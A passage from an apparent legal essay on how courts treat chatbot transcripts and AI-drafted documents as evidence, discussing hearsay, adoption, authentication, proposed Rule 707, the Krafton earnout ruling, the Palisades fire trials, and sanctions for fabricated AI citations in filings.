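### Authentication, completeness and unfair prejudice

Rule 901(a) requires enough evidence for a jury to find that an item is what the party offering it claims. This is a low bar, but the evidence the landlord needs depends on how the landlord describes the item. An email log and a witness from head office will easily show that it is "the report the manager sent", but not that it is "what the manager wrote", and the transcript would show that the manager did not write paragraph three. Cole asks who could lay the foundation for an AI-generated document, given that neither the person who wrote the prompt nor the data scientist who trained the model may know whether the output is accurate. If a party only wants to prove that the exchange took place, the provider's account records and some evidence of who was at the keyboard may be enough.

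Transcripts can also be fake. Matthewman's *The Coming Use and Misuse of Artificial Intelligence in the Courtroom* describes a Florida woman arrested for allegedly contacting her former boyfriend in breach of her bond conditions. She said he had made up her text messages with an app, and the allegation against her was later dropped. Furman's committee is holding a draft Rule 901(c) in reserve for such disputes. Anyone who alleges that generative AI fabricated an item "in whole or in part" would first need evidence of the fabrication, and the other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic.

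The draft rule covers text, and a manager might try to invoke it because AI produced part of the report. That should fail, because the report is what the landlord says it is, a document that the manager sent. The committee is in no hurry to adopt the rule. *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that only fifteen of the 931 federal judges who answered a survey had seen a litigant challenge a photograph, video or audio recording as a deepfake. That figure does not cover challenges to text.

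Completeness matters more for co-written text. Suppose the landlord shows the jury only the third paragraph. Under Rule 106, when one party introduces part of a statement, the other can require any other part, or any other statement, that the jury ought in fairness to consider with it. The manager would want the jury to see the prompt, which doesn't mention the brakes. Ordinarily the manager couldn't offer the prompt to prove what happened, because Rule 801(d)(2) covers a party's own statement only when the opposing side offers it. Since a 2023 amendment, however, a party can use Rule 106 to complete a statement despite a hearsay objection.

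Rule 106 may not cover the case where the landlord offers only the unsent output. The rule applies when a party introduces a "statement", and the landlord might argue that a chatbot's output isn't one. The manager could reasonably answer that Rule 801's definition of "statement" covers only the hearsay rules, because its heading limits it to "this article" and Rule 106 is in a different one. It would also be a perverse reading of the rules to let the landlord use the output as evidence of what the manager knew, but keep out the manager's actual words because the output wasn't a statement.

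Last, Rule 403 lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if the danger of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. A judge has good reason to exclude the unsent draft, since it proves very little and reads like a confession. There is less reason to exclude the report that the manager read and sent, because evidence isn't unfair merely for being damaging. If the manager claims not to have read the report, the judge first has to decide how far to believe that, and often only the manager knows whether it's true. Many judges would probably admit that report together with the prompt and let the jury decide.

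The manager might also want to run the prompt fifty times and show the jury how often the output mentions worn brakes. In United States v. Peterson (2019), which Furman's report cites, a federal appeals court upheld the exclusion of a demonstration showing how easy it is to fake a text message, because the defence hadn't connected it to the messages in the case. The manager's demonstration would use the prompt at issue, so the court would have more reason to admit it. The landlord could fairly ask whether the developer had changed the model since the crash.

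### Using an output to show what the user read

The landlord might instead offer the output to show that the manager had read a warning about the brakes. That use isn't hearsay, no matter who composed the warning, because it doesn't depend on the warning being true. Furman notes that when a party offers a statement to prove someone's state of mind, its relevance depends on that person having heard it. The landlord needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the manager read the warning. The transcript shows that the system returned the output, and a follow-up message about paragraph three would show that the manager read it.

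In the running example this doesn't help the landlord, because the draft came after the crash. The manager read it in the afternoon, so it can't show what the manager knew that morning. The draft could matter if the manager then sent the same van out again and it hit a cyclist. Even then, a manager who realised that the model had no source for the sentence could reasonably have thought it was made up.

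In *Can a Chatbot be a Witness?*, the American trial lawyer Victor Yannacone explains that courts have treated letters and diaries as especially good evidence of intent because the words presumably came from the writer's mind. A chat transcript looks similar, but a program wrote part of it. Yannacone accepts the accused's own messages in a criminal trial, where a jury can assess them like any other evidence. He thinks the chatbot's replies can show only what the accused read, though the accused's reactions to them may bear on intent or planning.

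Yannacone goes further and argues that the judge should exclude the exchange before the jury hears about it. His reasons are that nobody can cross-examine the program and that jurors who have read fluent, confident sentences can't disregard them, even if the judge tells them to.

Hearsay requires a declarant, and courts have concluded that material without one, such as the insurer's wind report, falls outside the hearsay rule. Jurors also regularly see photographs and breathalyser readings, which have no declarant. Part of his case rests on the mistaken claim that evidence law itself requires a declarant, so that words without a speaker are inadmissible from the start.

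The argument from cross-examination is better, but it applies only when a party wants the jury to believe what the program wrote. If prosecutors want to show that the accused read instructions for disabling an alarm, they don't need to test the program's memory or honesty. The defence can contest whether the accused read them and call its own witnesses. The constitutional right to confront witnesses doesn't obviously change this. In Smith v. Arizona (2024), as Furman summarises it, the Supreme Court found a violation when an expert disclosed another analyst's "testimonial hearsay" to the jury. That analyst was a person, and a program's reply isn't hearsay when prosecutors offer it only to show what the accused read.

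Yannacone's limit also leaves out adoption. Suppose the manager answers the draft with "yes, that's what happened, now make it shorter". The landlord can then use the sentence about the brakes for its truth under (B), because the manager has endorsed the account that contains it. Other replies are harder to interpret. A manager who writes "OK thanks" has endorsed very little. One who writes "Take out the bit about the brakes" might be hiding a fact or deleting a fabrication, and the jury would need to see the draft to have any chance of telling which.

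For the same reason, excluding the whole exchange would keep out too much evidence. It would remove the accused's own messages, which Yannacone accepts. If the judge kept those and cut only the replies, a message such as "the second one, but at night" would make no sense. Excluding everything would also hurt defendants who want to show that the program raised the idea and they resisted it. His worry about jurors is serious, but he cites no evidence that they can't follow an instruction about chatbot text. Rule 403 already lets a judge exclude replies that are inflammatory and prove little.

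### England's Criminal Justice Act 2003

For English criminal courts, section 115 of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 defines a statement as a person's representation of fact or opinion. The Act's hearsay rules cover a statement only if one of the person's purposes appears to have been to cause somebody to believe it, or to cause another person to act or "a machine to operate" on the basis that it is true. This wording fits a chatbot prompt well. A manager who types that a van hit the gate wants the chatbot to write on the basis that it did, so the facts in the prompt fall under the hearsay rules even if no human was meant to read them.

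The purpose test is close to a legal version of the intention account of assertion. If English prosecutors charged the company with a safety offence and relied on the unread report, the court would have to decide whether the manager's apparent purpose of making head office believe the report extended to the sentence about the brakes, which the manager hadn't seen. If it did, the prosecutors would need one of the Act's gateways to get the sentence admitted. These include the older common-law rules on admissions and a general gateway for the interests of justice. If it didn't, the sentence would fall outside the hearsay rules, much as it does in the United States.

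Section 129 deals with representations that a person didn't make but whose accuracy depends on information a person supplied. A party can use one as evidence of a fact only after proving that the information was accurate. This works sensibly for "a van struck the gate", because the accuracy of that sentence depends on what the manager typed. It works badly for statements the model made up, such as the one about the worn brakes. Nobody supplied any information for those, so the requirement has little bearing on them.

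HKU Law's *Shilun Zhou on Whether chatbot-generated opinion can be trusted* (2026) presents an article on the Act in which Zhou, a doctoral candidate, gives a different reason for caution. Most writers who would exclude a chatbot's opinions point to the lack of cross-examination. Zhou relies instead on virtue jurisprudence, which looks to the character and motives behind a judgement. Zhou argues that a chatbot can't have a moral motivation, so a judge can't justifiably believe what it says as testimony, however accurate it is. Zhou recommends this approach for China's evidence law, where Confucian ethics already emphasises moral responsibility.

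Unlike the objection from cross-examination, Zhou's objection wouldn't weaken if models became able to answer questions about their earlier outputs. But its reasoning might also discredit reluctant witnesses who testify only because a subpoena forces them to, and courts do believe such witnesses. It also applies only when someone asks the court to believe something because the chatbot said it. Prosecutors who rely on the manager's decision to send the report are asking the court to believe the manager, whose motives can be examined in the usual way.

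### Proposed Rule 707

American rulemakers have focused on whether AI evidence is accurate. Williams (2026), in *Rethinking Federal Rule of Evidence 707*, writes that courts currently assess AI evidence under Rule 702 when it amounts to expert testimony and under Rule 901 when it doesn't. Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert testifies, but its application is less clear when a party offers the output through someone who, in Furman's phrase, merely "pressed the button". Proposed Rule 707 would resolve this uncertainty by applying the expert standards to the output itself.

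The committee published a draft rule in August 2025. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) counted two hearings and more than 70 written comments, and most commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad. In May 2026 the committee rewrote the rule to cover "artificial intelligence", require advance notice and normally require an expert's explanation before admission. But it decided not to publish the new version until it had heard from specialists. The rule is not in force, and Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put the earliest possible start more than three years away. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a symposium in October 2026 was to consider whether the rule is necessary. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching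 toward mothballing" the project.

The redraft would do little for the manager anyway, because it applies only to output that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. If the model had written "worn pads increased the stopping distance by four metres", the landlord would have to show that the output rested on sufficient data and reliable methods, and would have no realistic hope of doing so. But "We knew the brakes were worn" is a claim about what some people knew, which an ordinary witness could make. Even where the rule did apply, validation studies and error rates would help a judge decide how far to trust the system, but not whether the manager had asserted anything.

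The committee divides its AI problems into evidence that everyone acknowledges came from AI and deepfakes that someone passes off as genuine. Matthewman, a federal magistrate judge, draws a similar line between acknowledged and unacknowledged AI evidence. He calls Rule 707 misguided because it seems to encourage AI evidence without a witness. The redraft partly meets this objection. The incident report fits neither of the committee's categories, because it is a genuine document from a real manager but nothing on its face shows that a model wrote its worst sentence.

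Bellin's alternative, which would affect attribution more directly, is to widen the definition of hearsay to include statements by AI. The unsent draft would then be hearsay if the landlord offered it for its truth, and the landlord would need an exception. The Haub Advocacy Blog doubts that the usual exceptions could work for AI, since a chatbot can't be startled and so can't make an excited utterance. Bellin, however, considers the hearsay framework "surprisingly well-suited" to the task. His optimism seems justified for the incident report, because adoption depends on what the manager did and not on any state of the model. If the manager sent the report unread, the court could no longer avoid deciding whether that counts as adoption.

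## Court cases that used chatbot transcripts to prove intent

Courts have begun to consider chatbot transcripts as evidence of users' motives. In Delaware, a judge drew on a chief executive's exchanges with ChatGPT to explain why the executive's company had fired the people who ran one of its studios. In Los Angeles, federal prosecutors showed jurors a defendant's exchanges with ChatGPT to suggest why he would have started a fire. Neither use depended on the model's replies being true. The Delaware judge looked mainly at advice that the model had written, while the Los Angeles jurors looked mainly at the defendant's own prompts.

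### Krafton's "no-deal" strategy

Krafton, a South Korean games publisher, bought Unknown Worlds, the studio behind the underwater game *Subnautica*, in 2021. It paid $500 million and agreed to pay the sellers an earnout of $3.12 for every dollar of the studio's revenue above $69.8 million, up to $250 million. The contract left the studio's founders, Charlie Cleveland and Max McGuire, and its manager, Ted Gill, in control of the studio, and Krafton could fire them only for cause. In March 2026, Vice Chancellor Will ruled in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc.* that Krafton had broken the contract.

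In May 2025, Krafton's finance staff forecast that releasing *Subnautica 2* in August would trigger an earnout of about $192 million. They valued the studio at less than half of that. Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, complained to his colleague Maria Park that the contract was a bad deal and that he would look like a "pushover". On June 2, Park warned him that firing the three for cause probably wouldn't cancel the earnout and might lead to a lawsuit. Kim then asked ChatGPT, which also said the earnout would be difficult to cancel. He passed this on to Park over Slack and added that Krafton had "a contract under which we can only be dragged around".

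At ChatGPT's suggestion, Kim then set up a task force called Project X, which was to either negotiate a deal on the earnout or carry out a "Take Over" of the studio. He also asked ChatGPT what to do if the negotiations failed. It produced a "Response Strategy to a 'No-Deal' Scenario", which Kim shared with Richard Yoon, Krafton's head of strategy and operations. Will found that Krafton followed most of its recommendations over the next month, and compared three of them with what the company did:

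| ChatGPT's recommendation | What Krafton did |
|---|---|
| Get in first with a public message about quality and fan trust, so that the dispute doesn't look like a big company against a small studio | Posted a message on the studio's websites on June 12, saying that it had asked the founders to lead the sequel again and, falsely, that they were considering it |
| Secure the "control points", including the rights to publish on Steam, an online games shop, and access to the code | Locked the studio out of publishing on Steam and ignored Gill's repeated requests to return control |
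| Prepare materials for a legal defence, such as memoranda on the contract and logs of communications | Sent the founders a legal letter on June 10 demanding that they go back to their old jobs, and collected evidence of Cleveland's film projects |

When talks with Gill stalled, Yoon wrote to Kim on June 27 that it might be easier "to just do a takeover". Kim replied, "Set a date." On July 1 Krafton fired all three, and the only reason it gave was that they intended to release the game too early. After the sellers sued, Krafton dropped that reason and argued instead that the founders had secretly stopped making games, and that all three had downloaded large amounts of company data.

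A match between advice and conduct is better evidence when the advice is unusual. Companies in a contract dispute usually consult lawyers and keep records, so Krafton might well have prepared its legal materials if Kim had never opened ChatGPT. Taking away a subsidiary's means of publishing its own game is much less routine. The order of events matters too. Yoon had circulated a draft announcement to fans on June 4, apparently before ChatGPT produced the strategy, so the public message may have been Krafton's idea first. (Kim suggested having ChatGPT write it.)

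But Krafton could gain little by arguing about who came up with the ideas. If Kim put them in his prompt, the plan was his from the start. If ChatGPT supplied them, Kim adopted them when he sent the document to Yoon, and the company did so when it acted on them. Either way, the strategy is evidence of what Krafton intended. The document would be irrelevant only if the resemblance were a coincidence, which is hard to believe because the chief executive requested the document and circulated it.

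Most of Will's inferences about motive don't depend on the model's words. Kim's wish to avoid the earnout is clear from his own messages, and he knew from Park that firing the three probably wouldn't cancel it. ChatGPT's answer, right or wrong, was further evidence of what he knew. Will's finding that Krafton "went searching for a pretext" rests on the company's changing explanations, Project X and witnesses the judge didn't believe. One Krafton employee had also written in May that people seemed to be looking for excuses not to pay.

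The strategy document added a written plan, with a "pressure and leverage package" and a list of steps. If Kim had read it and done nothing, it would have shown only that he asked what to do if talks failed, which any executive might ask. Its aggressive wording would have been weak evidence against him, because when describing the strategy Will quotes what ChatGPT wrote but not what Kim asked for. The wording became important because Kim shared the document and carried out its steps.

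Will treated a document from the other side similarly. Krafton suggested that the three had taken the data to set up a rival studio, citing a line in Cleveland's notes about starting a new company. Cleveland testified that he had been writing down what a friend said. Will accepted that these were "the musings of an outsider" and found no evidence that the three had considered the idea. Nobody acted on the friend's suggestion, whereas Krafton did act on suggestions that ChatGPT had composed for Kim's strategy document.

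Kim admitted at trial that he had deleted relevant ChatGPT logs, including the chat about whether Krafton could cancel the earnout. Will mentions the deletion in a footnote but doesn't rely on it in the passage on pretext. The surviving material may not be representative. It includes an answer Kim repeated to Park and a strategy he sent to Yoon, and people tend to pass on advice they take seriously. The missing chats could have contained more damaging prompts, or suggestions that Kim rejected.

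The title *How a Buyer's AI Conversations Sank Its Earnout Avoidance Strategy*, by Dhanawade, Favia and Stanger of Mayer Brown, overstates the role of the chats. The contract defined cause to include an "intentional act of dishonesty", which in Will's reading required an aim to deceive. The founders had been open with Krafton about their reduced roles. Will considered their downloads wrong, but they had made them to protect the studio's work. Krafton therefore had no cause to fire any of them, regardless of what Kim had asked ChatGPT.

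Motive was a second reason for rejecting the argument about the downloads. An employer who discovers misconduct after firing someone has to prove it would have fired them for that alone, and Will didn't believe Krafton would have. The judge put Gill back in charge, extended the earnout period by the length of his absence, and left any damages for a later phase. The sellers would probably have won this phase even if Kim had deleted everything.

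The reasoning in Krafton suits recommendations better than statements of fact. People can adopt a plan by carrying it out, but acting on a factual claim today doesn't mean they knew it last week. Suppose the depot manager reads "we knew the brakes were worn" in the draft report and orders brake checks on every van that afternoon. This shows that the manager took the sentence seriously, but not that anyone knew about the brakes before the crash, because a careful manager who had no idea where the sentence came from would order the same checks.

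### The Palisades fire trials

Jonathan Rinderknecht, an Uber driver, stood trial in June 2026 for starting a brush fire above Pacific Palisades in the first minutes of 2025. Firefighters soon contained it, but prosecutors said that it smouldered underground and flared up again on January 7 as the Palisades Fire, which killed 12 people. The defence stressed that investigators had found no accelerant, no witness who identified him and no confession (Hayes, 2026, *ATF agent testifies linking arson suspect to dark web and AI use*). Prosecutors used phone data and security footage to place him on the hillside. As a motive, they argued that he was upset at being alone on New Year's Eve and angry at the rich.

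Some of the evidence for this came from ChatGPT, which Rinderknecht had used months before the fire to make images of a burning city. In May, Judge Anne Hwang barred prosecutors from using the images (Associated Press, 2026), which his lawyer, Steve Haney, had called "very, very prejudicial". But she let them show the jury the prompts.

Jurors also saw some of ChatGPT's replies. News Times' *ChatGPT pushed back on LA fire suspect’s vision of burning city* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg story, describes a prompt asking for a tsunami, "a bunch of trees burning" and people "screaming and suffering and drowning". ChatGPT refused, saying OpenAI's content policy didn't allow "the depiction of widespread suffering". Rinderknecht answered, "That's the reality." When it refused again, he swore at it and told it to stick to what it had said at first.

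Haney's objection is the better explanation for why Hwang admitted the prompt but excluded the generated imagery. A realistic picture of people burning is more upsetting than a sentence asking for one, and it adds little to what the sentence reveals about the person who typed it. Another possible explanation is that Hwang was separating the defendant's words from the model's work, since Rinderknecht wrote the prompt and the model determined how every flame and face would look. That explanation fits less well because the jurors read ChatGPT's written refusals, which were also the model's work.

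The refusals did not harm the defence in this way, and the jury needed them to understand answers such as "That's the reality". ChatGPT had refused because of the content of a picture, and could have given the same answer to someone designing a poster for a disaster film. There was still some risk that jurors would take a refusal as a sign that ChatGPT had detected something dangerous about the defendant.

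Prosecutors also used other prompts. According to *Prosecutors used ChatGPT logs as evidence in the Palisades fire trial*, the defendant had asked ChatGPT "Why am I so angry all the time?" and made a screen recording of himself asking about blame for a fire. Fox News' *Palisades arson trial begins* mentions screenshots of a question about whether a cigarette could start a fire. Hayes adds that, shortly after investigators served a search warrant, the defendant asked how to delete all his video messages from iCloud.

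Rinderknecht composed all of these, so the jurors knew whose words they were but still had to work out what he meant. The image prompts suggest resentment, but he wrote them months earlier and didn't mention a plan. He could have asked the question about cigarettes because he feared he had started a fire by accident, or because he was preparing an innocent explanation for a fire he had lit on purpose. The screen recording fits the second reading slightly better, because most people don't record themselves asking a chatbot a question. The request about iCloud suggests that he had something to hide, but doesn't establish what.

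Prosecutors didn't depend on ChatGPT to show that he was angry, either. His Google searches included "kill all the billionaires". In Bloomberg Law's *Uber Rider Describes Palisades Fire Suspect’s ‘Incel Energy’*, a passenger recalls him swerving through traffic and ranting that "humanity is crumbling". People who are furious with the world may be more likely to start fires, but very few do, so more proof of his anger doesn't help the jury much in deciding whether he did. Michael Montevidoni, the agent who presented the chats, seems to have recognised this limit. When Haney asked him whether Rinderknecht had wanted to burn down rich people's houses, he said he couldn't speak to the defendant's intentions.

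The jury deadlocked, and Hwang declared a mistrial on June 26. The Associated Press' *10 jurors said Palisades Fire suspect isn't guilty* (2026) reported that ten of the twelve jurors had favoured acquittal. One juror told CBS that the logs didn't prove anything, according to TechSpot's *Prosecutors used a man's ChatGPT logs*. She said she talked to the bot all the time and was "angry" that prosecutors presented the defendant's use of it as a character flaw. Her reasoning was sound about the image prompts. If many people type gloomy or violent things into ChatGPT and hardly any of them commit arson, such prompts do little to identify an arsonist. Her reasoning is weaker for the request about iCloud, since few people would have reason to make one just after a search warrant.

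A second federal jury convicted Rinderknecht on November 20, after a 14-day retrial. IBTimes UK's *Man Who Asked ChatGPT About Cigarette Fire Liability Convicted in Palisades Fire* (2026) reports that he was found guilty on both arson counts and that sentencing is due in March 2027. It is unclear whether the second jury saw the same ChatGPT exchanges or any of the replies, but Eastman's *Jury Convicts Jonathan Rinderknecht in Palisades Fire Retrial* (2026) reports that jurors named his own testimony as key evidence.

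The outcomes of the two trials therefore don't show how persuasive the chats were, because the jurors were different people and those who convicted him had heard him testify. When a defendant testifies, prosecutors can also ask what he meant by a prompt, which is more useful than guessing from a log, and his answer may hurt him more than the prompt did.

### A confession typed by the user

The case of Ryan Schaefer raises fewer problems. Missouri prosecutors charged Schaefer, a university student, with felony property damage after somebody vandalised 17 cars in a campus car park in August 2025. Police said he told ChatGPT soon afterwards that he had been smashing cars, and asked whether he would go to jail.

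The defendant typed the confession himself, so nobody has to ask whether the words came from the model, and the rules on admissions treat a defendant's own message as his statement. The remaining doubts are the ones that arise about any informal confession, such as whether he was joking or whether somebody else had his phone. People have less reason to exaggerate to a chatbot than to friends they want to impress, but they often test a chatbot's response to invented situations, which they seldom do with friends. Police can check for both exaggeration and invention by comparing the message with the damage, the time and any security footage.

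Such a case would be much harder if the apparent admission appeared only in the model's reply. For example, a user might ask what happens to people who smash up cars, and the model might reply, "Because you damaged several vehicles, you could face a felony charge." The model may have used "you" for people in general, or wrongly assumed that the user was asking about themselves. A detective who searched the log for "you damaged" would find what looks like part of a confession, and would have to read the prompt to see that the user hadn't admitted anything.

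### Whose thinking privilege protects

Some transcripts never reach a jury, because the law protects confidential communications with a lawyer and, separately, "work product", which is material prepared for a lawsuit. In *United States v. Heppner*, a former executive facing fraud charges had used Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to work on his defence before his arrest. According to Gibson Dunn's *AI Privilege Waivers* (2026), he wanted to consolidate his thoughts and prepare to talk to his lawyers, and some of what he typed came from them.

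Judge Rakoff refused to protect the documents. According to the law firm O'Melveny, he reasoned that Heppner's conversations with Claude weren't confidential and that his lawyers hadn't directed him to have them. The second reason implies that the documents contained Heppner's thinking rather than his lawyers', even where the lawyers had supplied the information.

A New York judge reached the opposite result in *Assini v. Hayward*. *New York Court Protects ChatGPT Interactions as Work Product in Legal Case* (Miller, 2026) reports that Justice Rhonda Fischer protected a defendant's ChatGPT conversations as work product. This treats them much like a litigant's own notes. Both judges seem to have treated the documents as a record of the user's thinking and to have disagreed about whether the law protects it. Neither approach requires a judge to determine which sentences the model wrote.

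A defendant who wants the documents protected has good reason to describe them as a record of their own thoughts. If the court rejects that claim and prosecutors quote a damaging sentence, the defendant may later want to tell the jury that the sentence was only Claude's guess. Both statements could be true, because a document can contain both a person's thinking and a model's inventions, but a jury might not be sympathetic.

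### What reported cases can't show

*The Washington Post* counted twelve cases in August 2026. Even a complete list of such cases would be weak evidence of how reliably chats reveal intent, because prosecutors offer a transcript when it looks bad for the defendant, and journalists write about it when the chatbot makes a good story. IBTimes UK put Rinderknecht's question about cigarettes in its headline, although jurors had pointed to his testimony. Searches that find nothing incriminating are rarely reported.

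Suppose a million people ask a chatbot for violent images in a year, and ten of them go on to commit a violent crime. A newspaper that looked for such cases might find all ten, and each request would seem to have been a warning of the crime. Its coverage wouldn't include the other 999,990 people. Learning what a violent prompt reveals about its author would require comparing people who wrote one with similar people who didn't, and no collection of prosecutions provides that comparison.

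Verdicts don't settle how to read the chats either. Jurors don't have to give reasons, and those who speak to reporters afterwards may not speak for the others. They can convict on phone records alone, or accept the prosecution's reading of every prompt and still acquit because they doubt that the defendant was there. Krafton is more informative because Will explained the decision in writing, but it was a contract dispute decided on the balance of probabilities, while a criminal jury must be sure beyond reasonable doubt.

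The three cases also don't cover the running example, in which a model adds a damaging fact to a draft that its user then abandons or sends unread. Kim acted on what the model wrote, while Rinderknecht and Schaefer typed the words that prosecutors used against them. A lawyer who cites Krafton to show that "we knew the brakes were worn" binds the manager would have to point to something the manager did because of that sentence.

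## Court cases on signed statements and filings drafted by AI

The most common way to adopt words someone else wrote is to sign them. Courts rely on signatures for different purposes depending on who signs. When a lawyer signs a legal argument, the court needs someone to take responsibility for it. Who drafted the argument has never mattered much, since junior lawyers have always written documents for senior ones to sign. When a witness signs a statement, the court wants to learn what that person remembers, and signing someone else's account doesn't make it the witness's own memory.

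In most courts, a lawyer breaks no rule by filing a chatbot's draft after checking every line. Using a chatbot to draft a witness's statement may damage the evidence, even if the witness checks the draft just as carefully, because the judge can no longer tell what the witness would have said unprompted.

### What a lawyer's signature certifies

In US federal courts, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign every filing made for a client. By presenting the filing, the lawyer certifies, "after an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that the legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it, and that the factual claims have supporting evidence or probably will. Because the certification concerns the signer's inquiry, it applies in the same way whether the lawyer, a trainee or a chatbot wrote the brief.

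The first well-known case about a chatbot was Mata v. Avianca, which Judge Kevin Castel decided in New York in June 2023. Roberto Mata was suing the airline over a knee injury. His lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for research and cited several court decisions that didn't exist in a brief. Schwartz wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without reading the cases. When the airline's lawyers couldn't find the cases, Castel ordered LoDuca to produce copies. Schwartz got text for them from ChatGPT, and LoDuca filed it. Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he faulted the lawyers for standing by the cases after the court had questioned whether they existed.

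LoDuca was in much the same position as a depot manager who sends an incident report without reading it. He hadn't written the brief and had trusted the colleague who gave it to him, but he was responsible for all of it.

English courts reach a similar result through lawyers' professional duties. In Ayinde (2025), the Divisional Court in London heard two cases together. In one, a solicitor had relied on legal research by his client, who had used AI, and 18 of the 45 cases cited didn't exist. The court held that the duty to check falls on lawyers who use AI for research and equally on lawyers who "rely on the work of others who have done so". It compared this to relying on a trainee's work.

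In April 2026, Judge Grimshaw applied Ayinde in *Mrs Sabrena Rodney v Gee'z Micro Bar & Pitstop* (2026), an appeal in the County Court at Dudley that began as a small claim about the return of goods. Rodney's solicitors had filed three documents that cited cases wrongly or for points the cases didn't support. One contained the sentence "Relevance: your client was a litigant in person", which reads like advice to a lawyer and makes no sense in a lawyer's filing. Another still had "pp [ref]" where a page number belonged.

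The solicitor in charge, Mahmood Hussain, explained that a paralegal had used research tools, including an assistant built into the firm's case management software, to summarise possible authorities. The summaries were meant to be internal working notes. Hussain looked through them but didn't verify the cases, and the summaries ended up among the papers for the court.

The firm's written argument ended with the name of its director, Kossar Qureshi, who said she had neither drafted nor reviewed it. She and Hussain said software had inserted her name automatically. Grimshaw struggled to accept this, because the name stood at the end, where an author signs off, and most of the firm's other documents didn't have it. If the explanation was true, software may have supplied both the argument and the name of the person vouching for it. Grimshaw held that Qureshi bore some responsibility anyway, because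 she ran the firm and her name was on the document. He referred both solicitors to their regulator.

Some American courts also ask who composed a filing. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), an interim report by a body that advises on the civil courts of England and Wales, gives examples. The federal court for northern Texas requires lawyers who use generative AI to prepare a brief to disclose this on its first page. A magistrate judge in Pennsylvania wants them to identify the tool and the passages it generated, and to certify that they have verified every citation.

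The Council proposed no such rule for pleadings and legal arguments, provided that each bears the name of a lawyer who takes professional responsibility for it. It expected disclosure to lead to extra questions and delay as AI becomes part of ordinary legal software. It also worried that naming the tool might suggest responsibility had moved from the lawyer to the tool. Even Garfield Law, a firm whose AI platform produces simple court documents, had to designate solicitors who remain accountable.

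The Council has the stronger argument about citations, because an opponent can look up a case no matter who cited it, although disclosure might prompt a more careful check. No one can check a witness's memory this way.

### Carelessness and dishonesty

Lawyers are at fault for filing a citation unchecked, and saying "the model wrote it" amounts to admitting that they did so, even though it may well be true. They also can't easily claim that the error surprised them. Grimshaw pointed out that the solicitors' regulator warned in 2023 that language models produce "highly plausible but incorrect results".

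The explanation can still affect how serious the fault is. Under the test in Ayinde, placing false material before a court can be contempt only if the person knows it is false or lacks an honest belief that it is true, so negligence isn't enough. Grimshaw thought Hussain had shown "reckless disregard for ensuring accuracy" but hadn't deliberately tried to mislead anyone, so he didn't start contempt proceedings. He also took into account that the cases all seemed to exist, that both solicitors had apologised, and that the errors had made little difference to the litigation apart from wasting the court's time.

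This test applies less clearly to someone who signs a document without reading it. A lawyer who trusts a research tool has an honest belief in its results, even if that belief is foolish. Someone who never read paragraph three has no particular belief about it, so "lack of an honest belief" could literally describe them. Grimshaw didn't have to resolve this, since Hussain had read the material. A court might credit the signer with a general belief that the whole document was sound, but that would be harder to accept if the signer knew the tool often invented things.

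Lying about using AI is riskier for a lawyer than using it. The other case in Ayinde concerned a barrister who had cited five cases that didn't exist and denied using AI. The court reasoned that she had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and falsely denied it, and that either would be contempt. It decided against contempt proceedings, partly because she was so junior, and referred her to her regulator. In Mata, too, the court found bad faith in large part because of what the lawyers did after the airline challenged the cases, including LoDuca's false claim to the court that he was on holiday.

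A dishonest lawyer could blame a chatbot for a case the lawyer had made up. The chat transcript would often expose the lie, and a lawyer who claimed to have lost it would look worse. Carelessness alone can lead to a costs order or a referral to the regulator, so the lie would mainly help the lawyer avoid contempt proceedings or a criminal charge.

People without lawyers have no professional duties of this kind, but they are still responsible for what they file. The Law Society of Ireland's *London court absolves mother after AI use* reports on D (a child), in which the judge cleared a mother who had represented herself of "any intention to mislead the court". He added that AI isn't an authoritative body of legal knowledge. By contrast, Wilson LLP's *Judicial warnings against unverified AI use* describes a family case in which the court ordered a father to pay costs. His conduct included both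 relying on fabricated case law and making unfounded allegations, so it's unclear how much the fabricated cases contributed to the order.

A misleading document can also cast doubt on accurate ones from the same lawyers. In the High Court's *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith* (2026), an insolvency judge was concerned about misleading statements in two letters from the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Construction Industry Law Letter's *Use of artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the case as one in which the court admonished lawyers over AI. Judges almost always decide this sort of application on paper, but this judge wondered whether he could rely on the firm's other documents, so he had the applicant come to court to confirm his own witness statement.

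Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about material that AI invented. It held several hundred decisions by the end of 2025 and has grown since. The total is a poor measure of how often lawyers and litigants file invented citations, because it leaves out those that nobody noticed, and part of the growth may come from opponents checking more often.

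### Experts who sign for a model's work

Experts who sign opinions vouch for their sources, even though they may properly rely on other people's work. In Kohls v. Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general defended a state law on election deepfakes with a declaration by Jeff Hancock, a Stanford professor who studies deception and technology. The declaration cited two academic articles that didn't exist. Hancock had used GPT-4o while drafting, and explained that he had typed "[cite]" as a reminder to himself to add references. The model had apparently replaced the reminders with made-up citations.

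The Civil Justice Council describes the misinformation as accidental. But Hancock had signed the declaration under penalty of perjury, and although he stood by its substance, the judge excluded all of it in January 2025 and refused to let the attorney general file a corrected version. This was harsher than striking out two references, but it is defensible. A judge consults an expert because she can't assess the field herself, so she has to trust the expert's care on points she can't check.

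An expert may also need to explain how a model reached a result. The law firm Ashurst cites Matter of Weber, a 2024 New York case in which an expert used Microsoft's Copilot to check a calculation of damages. He couldn't recall his prompts, which weakened his evidence. The judge put a similar question to Copilot on three computers and got three slightly different figures. Without the prompts, nobody could tell whether the expert's figure came from a different question or from chance.

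In a 2025 survey that the Civil Justice Council quotes, 20% of 525 experts had used AI in their work as expert witnesses. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reported in November that a judge had told experts to be open about using AI.

### Statements that must come from the witness

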